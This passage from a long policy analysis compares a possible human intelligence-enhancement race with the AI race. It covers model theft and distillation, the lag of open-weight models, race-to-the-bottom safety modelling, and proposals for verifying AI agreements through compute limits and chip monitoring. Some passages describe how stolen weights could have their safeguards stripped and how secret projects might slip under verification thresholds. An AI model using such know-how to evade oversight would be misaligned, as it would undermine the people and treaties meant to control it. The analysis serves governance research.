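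All this weakens a race, because states speed up when they fear what a rival will soon be able to do. In 1914 some German generals wanted war before Russia finished rearming, which they expected around 1917. A rival whose workforce will be an eighth of a point cleverer in 2061 is much less frightening, and a leader who does worry has time to respond in other ways.

Governments do sometimes invest for the distant future when it is cheap. In the 1830s Sweden began planting about 300,000 oaks on the island of Visingsö to supply its navy with timber for warships. The trees were ready in the 1970s, long after navies had switched to steel. Embryo selection could also be cheap for a state if parents paid for it. A government that only allowed clinics to sell embryo scores, or covered the scoring for couples who were having IVF anyway, would spend very little and might never have to announce a national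 goal. Its rivals could do the same, so competition could grow even though leaders seem unwilling to sacrifice much for such a distant benefit.

The delay also matters less to leaders who can claim credit early. They could celebrate the first thousand births as a national achievement years before anyone could measure a benefit, and a rival's leader might feel obliged to respond. If iterated selection worked, leaders would also be comparing a very small gain with a very large one, and some might worry about a rival's infants because they could be prodigies by age 20.

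A treatment that worked on adults would change the incentives most, because its benefits would arrive within a single term of office and go to people already running laboratories and armies. A government that learned of a rival's successful trial would have the same reason to hurry as the German generals had, and even less time to decide.

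## Whether a lead can be copied, stolen or made decisive

A rival's lead is less alarming if others can copy it, and more alarming if it is likely to grow. Rivals can imitate a new AI model within months, but a leader whose models speed up its own research might get too far ahead to catch. In an enhancement race, a rival could copy the leader's laboratory methods but would still have to wait for its own children to grow up.

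### How rivals copy an AI model

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief with enough chips could retrain the model or strip out its safeguards. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. Thieves also want the knowledge used to build a model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies.

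Many AI developers give their models' weights away. Chinese companies make most of the strongest "open-weight" models, which appeal to customers mainly because they are cheap. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that they can cost up to 50 times less than the leading models for many routine tasks (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

Rivals can also learn from a model they can't download. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over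 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In September 2026 OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The same month the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy.

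The American companies making these accusations have interests of their own, since they compete with the firms they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for keeping export controls on chips. After American officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model this way, several researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Borrowing also goes both ways, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

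Copied models usually perform worse than the originals. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy nearly as large scored 62.1%, and a very small one scored 33.8%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports these results and estimates that distillation could let a follower reach similar ability with several times less computing power. That would help a great deal, but the gap in computing can be larger. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also concluded that copied models fall short of the originals and compete by selling for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

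### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025. By May 2026 the average for the year was four months. The gap looks wider on tests that followers can't prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten months when they are private.

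The size of the American lead over China in AI depends on the test, and Kimi K3 is an example. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks, and Axios took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Amodei had been talking about hacking, which British and American government evaluators then tested. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

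By October, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, matched the cyber ability of the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI's researchers used it to build working attacks on the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A half-year lead can therefore matter a great deal to a government that wants to stay ahead while doing little to protect people whose computers are unpatched.

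### Whether a small AI lead could become decisive

Fear of a decisive lead rests largely on the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. Faster research does not by itself lengthen a lead, but it increases the progress made in each month of it. Suppose two developers improve by the same rule, where the better a developer's AI is, the faster the developer builds the next one. The follower then reaches each stage a fixed number of months after the leader. If research ran ten times faster, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century's progress in a decade, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old speed.

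The lead, measured in months, grows only if the follower advances more slowly than the leader did from the same point. The follower might have fewer chips, which limit how many AI researchers a company can run. Epoch AI expects that this could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing stayed the same. The leader might also keep its best model for its own research, leaving rivals only older models to distill. They would then have to steal the best model's weights, and a theft would be far more valuable then than it is now.

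Even a lead of several years might not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949, yet in that time the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. America had few bombs at first and little desire for another war. Soviet spies also shortened the monopoly. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the design dropped on Nagasaki, though the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build a reactor, much as someone who stole a model's weights would still need chips. Superintelligence might be easier to use than a bomb, however, because a government that would never destroy a rival's cities might be willing to disable its data centers.

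Competition between AI developers so far suggests that one developer need not win everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. The top ten models came from several companies and scored so closely that the researchers thought the companies were probably only a few months apart. Breakthroughs have also spread quickly. OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which worked through problems step by step before answering, had imitators within months, and some of them needed several times less computing power to train. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one company jumps ahead and the others reverse-engineer its advance and catch up. Some companies may not even be trying to build the best model, since a cheap one that is good enough can attract more customers.

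All this happened while people did most of the research and companies sold access to their best models. The argument for a decisive lead is about what happens after both conditions change, so the record can't settle it.

### Abilities that stay in people

Enhanced people can't be copied like an AI model's files, but they can emigrate. The biochemist Katalin Karikó grew up and trained in Hungary, then moved to the United States in 1985. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, published a way to keep the immune system from overreacting to laboratory-made messenger RNA. The German company BioNTech later used the discovery in a COVID-19 vaccine given worldwide. Hungary had paid for her education but gained little more from the vaccine than many other countries did.

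Many enhanced people would probably have careers like Karikó's. Emigration already affects the AI race, and Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. If enhanced scientists moved to a rival country, their home country would lose their work and the rival would gain it. A state could close its borders, as East Germany did in 1961 after millions of its people had left. But that would also cut its scientists off from foreign colleagues and waste some of the advantage of having them.

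Rivals could copy the method of enhancement much more easily than the results. Like an AI model's weights, a polygenic score is a list of numbers in a file. Even if the score were kept secret, a rival could recover it through something like distillation. The score is a weighted sum, so each genome with a known score gives one equation in the unknown weights. A rival that could submit as many suitably varied genomes as there were variants in the score could solve for the weights exactly. If the seller accepted uploaded DNA data, the rival could use made-up genomes. The stolen score would work less well in a population with different ancestry, so the rival might still need its own data.

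Laboratory techniques spread through people and publications. The first baby conceived by IVF, Louise Brown, was born in Britain in July 1978. The first IVF births in Australia and the United States followed in 1980 and 1981. In 2000, when Brown turned 22, clinics in dozens of countries offered IVF. A country that invented a better method of enhancement could likewise lose its technical lead long before its first enhanced children started work. Repeated selection in the laboratory would be harder to reproduce than early IVF, but the country would need to keep its method secret for more than two decades to be the only one with it when those children grew up.

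The children already born would remain an advantage, which a rival could reduce only by offering them better jobs.

### One year ahead

Ho and colleagues also estimated that better training methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about sixfold a year. This is a rough central estimate, and results for different families of models ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold cut. At the sixfold rate, a company whose methods were a year ahead could match its rival's model with a sixth of the computing power. If both had the same computing power, its model would be better by about half of what the leading models usually gain in a year.

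In an enhancement race, a country one year ahead would have one more enhanced cohort than its rival, equal to one fortieth of its workforce. If a tenth of each cohort gained five IQ points, as in the earlier example of embryo selection, the extra cohort would raise the average worker's IQ by 0.0125 points.

| | One year ahead in AI methods | One year ahead in enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader has | The same model for about a sixth of the computing power | One more enhanced cohort, a fortieth of the workforce |
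| When it takes effect | After the next training run | When the first children start work, after about 22 years |
| How long it lasts | Until rivals learn the methods, which may take months | About 40 years, until both workforces consist entirely of cohorts from the program |

The two figures measure different things, so dividing one by the other would not show how much bigger an AI lead is. Sixfold is the reduction in the computing needed to make one product, which does not make the model six times as intelligent. One fortieth is the share of a population that has changed, and it does not measure how much each person has gained. To compare their effects on national power, a government would also need to know how much a better model or a cleverer worker adds to the economy or the army, and economists disagree about both.

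A company can replace every copy of its old AI model on the day it releases a new one, while a country replaces about a fortieth of its workers each year. The country's oldest enhanced workers would also have received the weakest version of the enhancement method.

### Whether nations gain more than individuals

The gain from a cleverer workforce may be larger than the sum of the workers' individual gains. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, argues this in his book *Hive Mind*. According to *Book Review: Hive Mind*, from the blog Slate Star Codex, he starts from the paradox that IQ is only weakly related to a person's income, but a country's average IQ predicts its wealth very well. In Jones's estimates, one more IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for a person and about 6% higher output per head for a country.

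The basic reason, Jones says in *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*, is that people "rely on each other to get things done". A skilled surgeon achieves more with a careful team, and everyone is better off if voters and officials think further ahead. Jones also reviewed decades of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average SAT score, which is closely related to IQ.

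Critics say the data behind the comparison between countries are unreliable. The best-known tables of national IQ come from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, who relied on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and filled gaps with figures from neighboring ones. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and his colleagues found that Lynn had left out many African samples with higher scores. International school tests use much better samples, and the economists Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that countries with higher scores on them grew faster. But this does not show whether higher scores cause growth or result from it, because wealth also buys the schooling, food and health care that raise scores.

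Evidence from migration is also inconclusive. Someone who moves from a poor country to a rich one often earns several times as much for similar work, without becoming any cleverer. Most economists attribute the gain to the rich country's machinery, laws and institutions. Jones could answer that clever neighbors built those institutions and keep them working.

The dispute makes little difference for embryo selection. In the earlier example, the average worker in 2061 is 0.125 IQ points cleverer, which raises output by about 0.1% at 1% a point and by 0.75% at Jones's 6%. Even the larger gain is less than five months of growth for an economy growing 2% a year. If most parents used strong methods, the difference between 1% and 6% would be enormous, and a rival's fear would depend on which figure its advisers believed.

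### Trading safety for speed

Copying can make a race more dangerous even while it makes a decisive lead less likely. A simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why. In the model, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

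A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity toward the rival. If $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those it has added a risk of $\varepsilon$ for nothing. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, that is, when $se/\mu = 1/n$. This gives

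$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when each knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Maximum capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
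| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity always raises the risk. More teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Risk falls as skill matters more relative to risk-taking (a higher $\mu$), because a team can gain little by skimping on safety if skill decides the race.

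Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs to consider only the team in second place. If the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, its safety level is $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1. With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the second team copies the leader's work and halves the lead, the chance rises to 85%.

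The AI race resembles this last case, since companies publish test scores and the leaders are close together. On this model, distillation and theft would push the leader to take more risks. A government that wanted a careful leader might therefore prefer a wide lead, but a wide lead would also bring the leader closer to a decisive advantage over everyone else. The model may overstate this conflict, because it assumes that all safety work slows development. Some safety work makes AI more useful, since customers want a system that does what they ask.

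Armstrong and colleagues suggest that their model can apply to other races, especially those in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Enhancement has no finish line. A badly edited embryo harms a child and that child's descendants, while a rogue superintelligence could harm every country. A government would also learn very slowly how good its methods were, which puts an enhancement race nearer the safest column of the table. Enmity might also be lower if rivals benefited from each other's medical discoveries.

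But many more countries could enter an enhancement race, since dozens have IVF clinics and very few can train a leading AI model. In the column where teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, 20 teams with an enmity of only 0.2 face a 75% chance of disaster, compared with 50% for two bitter enemies. Each of the 20 has so little chance of winning that it gives up little by being careless. The 75% figure is too pessimistic for enhancement to the extent that a country can come fifth and still do well. But a government that believed only first place counted might still behave like one of the 20 teams.

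## What rival states could see and verify

A government can match or bargain over a rival's enhancement program only if it knows the program exists. A large program would be hard to hide. Treating a tenth of a nation's parents would take thousands of embryologists, buildings full of incubators and DNA sequencers, and a lot of public money. Foreign diplomats could read the job advertisements and track the share of births that follow IVF, which many countries publish.

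A rival could see that a country was expanding fertility treatment, but not why. By 2025 every Chinese province covered some IVF under public health insurance, because the government wants more births. The same clinics could score embryos for intelligence, so a rival might mistake the insurance coverage for the start of an enhancement program.

The research would leave traces too. Scientists like to publish, and a good polygenic score requires DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people. But a state with a national examination already has the test results. More than 13 million people registered for China's university entrance exam in 2024. Reading the DNA of a million of them at about $50 each would cost $50 million, and officials could describe the project as medical research.

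### What a DNA test could prove

Embryo selection doesn't alter DNA, so nothing in a child's genome would prove that a clinic had chosen the embryo. Editing does alter DNA, but in the excerpt Quartz published, Metzl argues that an inspector would usually need the person's genome from before the change. Very few people have a record of their DNA from a few days after conception.

Inspectors could often detect editing by comparing a child's DNA with the parents' DNA. A child normally has about 70 mutations that neither parent carries, scattered more or less at random. If an inspector found 300 new variants, all linked to intelligence, editing would be the only plausible explanation.

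Selection is harder to prove, but parents' DNA would help there too. The best of ten embryos scores about 1.54 standard deviations above the average for its parents' children. About one ordinary child in 16 scores that high by chance, so an inspector could not prove selection from a single family. The chance that ten ordinary children from different families would average that high is less than one in a million. An inspector who could test ten suspected families would therefore have a strong case, provided the inspector's score was similar to the clinic's. Random testing would be impractical if only one child in a thousand came from the program, because the inspector would need DNA from millions of families to detect it.

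Very strong enhancement would be easier to recognize. Suppose repeated selection raised a child's expected IQ by 45 points, using a genetic score that accounts for 33% of the variation in IQ. The child's genetic score would then be more than five standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in ten million reaches by chance. An inspector could recognize this from the child's DNA alone. The inspector would still have to find the child, and no government is likely to let a rival collect its citizens' DNA.

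### He Jiankui's secret

He Jiankui's experiment shows how long a small project can stay hidden. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that He Jiankui applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethical approval on 7 March 2017 and began meeting couples that June. Eight couples enrolled. In April 2018 several American colleagues learned that one of the women was pregnant, and she gave birth to twins that October.

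The public learned of He Jiankui's trial on 25 November, more than 20 months after the application. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) reported it first, after its reporter found trial documents that He had posted in a Chinese registry that month.

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, listed about 60 people outside the study, including a Nobel laureate, who already knew or suspected what was happening. Some objected strongly in private and some seemed pleased, but none told the public. According to Greely's *Book excerpt from CRISPR People*, several organizers of a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong had heard rumors roughly a month before it began.

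He Jiankui wanted to be famous for his embryo-editing work and was already planning to announce it. A state would have no reason to list its program in a public registry, and it could imprison people who talked. But He's project involved only eight couples and became public after 20 months, while a national program would need far more couples and would have to stay hidden for about 20 years.

The case also shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible. Chinese investigators concluded that He Jiankui had evaded supervision and forged documents. The Harvard geneticist George Church found it inconceivable that the government had been surprised, given China's surveillance system. He Jiankui had written in a text message that he had discussed the timing of the announcement with "Mayor Xie", whom two associates identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. The message does not prove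 that Beijing was involved, and his later prison sentence suggests that national leaders did not approve. A foreign government that discovered a similar project during a tense period might be less willing to believe that a scientist had acted alone.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them, many in a supposedly civilian drug enterprise called Biopreparat. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but they learned the scale of the program only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Fertility clinics could provide similar cover for an enhancement program. But the enhanced children would grow up among neighbors and teachers, and some might later move abroad, where a foreign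 government could test their DNA.

### Ten thousand secret births

The hardest case is a small program that uses a very strong method. Suppose 10 million babies are born in a country each year, 10,000 of them (0.1%) come from a secret program, and those 10,000 grow up to have an average IQ of 145. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 15 points. No current method comes close to a gain of 45 points, so the table also shows the result for a gain of 5 points, which is generous for embryo selection today.

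| IQ above | Among 10 million ordinary births | Among 10,000 secret births averaging 145 | Among 10,000 secret births averaging 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 13,500 | 5,000 | 38 |
| 160 | 320 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 175 | 3 | 230 | 0 |

The strong program would add about 1,600 people above 160 to the 320 the country would otherwise have, for a total six times as large. If the enhanced children's scores varied less than other people's, with a standard deviation of 12 points, only about 1,060 of them would exceed 160. The figures for 175 are the least reliable, because so few people score that high that test designers can hardly check whether the bell curve still holds.

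The country's average IQ would rise by 0.045 points. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, samples several thousand students in a typical country, so a sample of 6,000 would probably include about six of the secret children. They would raise the country's PISA score by about 0.3 points, well within the margin of error of several points.

Ten thousand births a year would not need many buildings. One fertility hospital in Changsha, China, has reported about 40,000 treatment cycles in a year, which could be enough. Keeping people quiet would be harder. With repeated selection, most of the women would carry children who were not genetically theirs, and after 20 years the program would involve 200,000 children and up to 200,000 mothers. Any family that took a commercial ancestry test might learn that mother and child were not related and start asking questions.

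Weak methods don't allow this kind of secrecy. If all 10 million children gained 5 points, the country would add about 900 people above 160, fewer than the secret program would. To get a large effect with today's methods, a government would have to involve most of its population, and everyone would notice. As the methods improved, a much smaller program could have the same effect, so detection would become both harder and more important.

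### Twenty years' warning

Even a strong program would give rivals some warning. A state that learned of the births immediately would have about 20 years to respond before the oldest children started work, and one that learned of them when those children were ten would still have about ten years.

But the warning is less useful to a government that wants to respond with its own enhancement program. If it learned of the births after ten years, had an equally good method and started at once, it would remain ten cohorts behind. In the example above, those cohorts would contain about 16,000 enhanced people with IQs above 160. It would do best to use the time for responses that take less than 20 years, such as recruiting foreign scientists, building better AI or negotiating.

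### What outsiders can see of an AI program

The AI race depends on large physical infrastructure that outsiders can partly observe. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2% of the country's economic output, and that worldwide spending on data centers will approach $1 trillion. The data centers are visible from space, and the chips come from a handful of suppliers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Outsiders also track quarterly deliveries. Epoch AI found that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026.

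Activity inside the buildings is much harder to see. Epoch AI considers its estimates of each developer's computing power use more tentative than its usual work. Algorithms and weights are information, so satellites can't photograph them. A developer can also keep its best model to itself. Outsiders learned about three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, only because the company chose to publish a chart that included them on 4 December 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

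The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that outsiders generally overestimate the computing power used to train the company's models, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that developers usually keep training compute figures secret for competitive reasons. Willison (2025) quoted an earlier correction, in which Anthropic told a commentator that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below the same threshold and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

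Suppose that an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second and that a training run uses 40% of its capacity. With 25,000 chips, $10^{26}$ operations would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{25{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 10^7 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 116 days. Those chips would be about an eighth of one percent of the world's total, and would use about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. The proportion is close to that of the 10,000 secret births in a country of 10 million. The calculation covers only the final training run, though, and a developer also needs chips for the experiments that show how to do it, unless it can steal or copy the results.

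Secrecy also gives an advantage sooner in AI than in human enhancement. Anthropic's August model remained out of public view for up to four months, about as long as the lead that the best closed models hold over open ones. An enhancement program kept secret for 20 months, as He Jiankui's work was, would gain a lead of fewer than two annual cohorts.

### Proposals for verifying an AI agreement

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would let states check whether others were obeying an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to check that each declared project was what its owner claimed and that nobody was running an undeclared one.

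Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to verify each other's AI work. Security features in the chips could record what the chips had done. External devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and others could measure the chips' power use and compare it with the declared work. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and espionage. States could start using these three quickly, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. The technical methods could eventually be more precise, though a determined state could probably get around them until researchers solved several hard problems.

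*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that even under pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that because few players control the necessary computing power, only a few would need to agree to a verification system.

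Much of this work treats computing power as a stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, uses a limit on the computing power of a training run because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to verify it directly. Anthropic's disclosure makes the limit less useful. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements of this kind. The post gives the example of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for slowing AI development under which developers would publish their algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, the plan would give a secret project the algorithms it needs.

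One commenter on the post was less worried. McCandlish had said "most" models, so the most capable ones may have used more computing power. The commenter guessed that Anthropic's strongest model in the middle of the year had needed $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and that newer methods would cut this to about $10^{26}$. On those figures, inspectors could still catch an attempt to match the leaders, but they would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved. At $10^{25}$ operations, the level Anthropic now recommends for regulation, 2,500 H100s could finish a training run in the same 116 days.

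Other proposals would put inspectors inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors in their offices. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen want companies to log everything their chips do and publish the share of computing used to make AI more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that a company could cheat under the basic version, but think stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%.

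These ideas are easier to apply to companies under one government than to rival states. Amodei puts global coordination last of three steps and warns that verifying compliance would be difficult. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue on AI to start preparing verification measures now.

Of the six methods, only whistleblowers, interviews and espionage would carry over easily to an agreement on enhancement, because fertility clinics don't need scarce chips. DNA tests would come closest to a technical method. A laboratory that both sides trusted could examine samples and report only whether they contained signs of strong enhancement, without showing the rival the genomes themselves. States would also have far longer to set this up than they have for AI.

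### Being seen

Good information can calm a rivalry. In the late 1950s, when American politicians feared a missile gap in the Soviet Union's favor, the United States had only scattered evidence about Soviet missiles. Photographs from its first spy satellites helped show in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles able to reach America. Satellites later let both countries check compliance with arms treaties without sending inspectors. An enhancement program that rivals could see clearly might be similarly reassuring, at least while its methods were weak.

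Clear information can also make competitors reckless. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes more risk when it knows it is behind. In an enhancement race, the more likely danger is that other countries would copy a successful program. Healthy, gifted children in an open program would show foreign parents and politicians that the method worked, which they could not see if the program were secret.

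He Jiankui's gene-edited twins prompted restraint rather than competition. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling the experiment "crazy", and China tightened its laws. But other governments had little reason to envy the result, since one twin had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene and would not have been protected from HIV.

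## How an enhancement race and an AI race would affect each other

The United States and China, the states best able to pay for a national enhancement program, also lead the AI race, so a move in one race would change their aims in the other. Benson-Tilsen, who favors enhancement, has listed ways it might make AI more dangerous and ways it might make AI safer. He wrote the pessimistic list, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, partly to test his own beliefs. He thinks many of its entries are false or give the wrong emphasis, but says some give him pause.

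### A reason to hurry toward AGI

A government that discovers a rival's enhancement program can't catch up by copying it, because its own enhanced children will always be some years behind. AI is one of the few responses that could work before the rival's children grow up. Benson-Tilsen suggests that regimes might pursue AGI more urgently if others were enhancing their populations without sharing the methods. AI companies might hurry too, fearing that enhanced people would replace or stop them.

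Fear of a rival's enhancement program could speed up the AI race as soon as the program became public, while any benefits from the enhanced generation would take twenty years to arrive. The effect would depend on what governments already believed about AGI. A government that expected AGI by 2030 would have little reason to fear a rival's newborns. The fear would matter most to a government that thought AGI was possible but distant and had held back for safety, and an AI treaty would depend on governments like that.

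Quarrels over enhancement could also make agreements on AI harder to reach. Benson-Tilsen imagines countries too busy fighting over embryos to negotiate about anything else, and expects a regime that defied international pressure on enhancement to defy limits on AI as well. During the Cold War, conflict elsewhere only sometimes held up arms control. In May 1972 the United States mined North Vietnam's harbors, which Soviet ships were using, and less than three weeks later the two superpowers signed their first treaty limiting nuclear arms. But when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to put off ratifying the next one.

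### Where enhanced people would work

Benson-Tilsen divides the research that leads toward AGI into "Red", large training runs that push proven ideas further, and "Blue", blue-sky research in search of new ideas. He expects extra intelligence to help Blue research more than Red, because Blue depends more on difficult ideas. Regulators would find Blue research hard to control, since they can locate a data center much more easily than a theorist with an ordinary computer. Red research would gain less directly, but it has the money and prestige to recruit. Enhanced children would grow up hearing both warnings about AI and how much AI researchers earn, and the warnings have not stopped people from joining the field so far.

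Intelligence enhancement might help alignment research less than it helps AI development. AI developers can try many ideas, quickly see which ones work and combine them. Alignment researchers don't yet have an AGI to test their ideas on. Much of their progress consists of learning why an approach fails, and newcomers must understand those failures before they can contribute. Benson-Tilsen infers that alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely able people, while AI development also benefits from many who are only somewhat smarter. If so, the early years of an enhancement race would help AI development more than alignment, because embryo selection can only make people somewhat smarter and the stronger methods are still far off.

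Enhancement could do harm even if it sped up AI capabilities and alignment research equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is 30 years away, alignment would take 60 years to solve, and governments would need 20 years to agree on strict limits. The limits would then arrive ten years before AGI. If enhanced researchers doubled the speed of both fields, alignment would take 30 years and AGI 15. Agreeing on limits might still take 20 years, because it depends on patient explanation and on older, unenhanced politicians coming to terms with an unfamiliar danger. AGI would then arrive five years before the limits.

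All this matters only if people are still doing AI research when the enhanced children grow up. If Patel or Millidge is right about the pace of AI, machines will have taken over that work long before. Enhanced people could speed up AGI, or help make it safe, only if AI progresses more slowly than that.

### Whether smarter people would be more careful

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen compares the leaders of AI research to people watching the start of a pandemic. Someone who has understood exponential growth since childhood can look at the first thousand cases and immediately be afraid. He thinks sufficiently able AI researchers would likewise see AGI as an immediate danger. Today's researchers can dismiss their critics as people who don't understand the technology, but that would be harder if the critics were obviously smarter and better informed.

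He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but only someone who knows where to cut and what to do afterwards can help them. AGI is worse than surgery if the first serious mistake kills everyone, because nobody could learn from it. People would have to understand the problem in advance, which would make extra intelligence especially valuable.

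But recognizing the danger has not stopped people from building AI. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their companies kept building more powerful models. Each could argue that if it stopped, a less careful rival would win. A smarter executive would see the force of both that argument and the warnings. Greater intelligence would help more if it made people better at reaching agreements, and Benson-Tilsen hopes that richer and more capable states would be better at working out treaties.

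He also hopes that enhanced people would supply the benefits that companies use to justify AGI. The public might see no need to risk building AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and slowing aging. But developers also want AGI because they expect it to be cheaper than people, easier to direct and available much sooner. And a government that wants AGI for its army would still want it even if enhanced people cured cancer.

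### The reversal test

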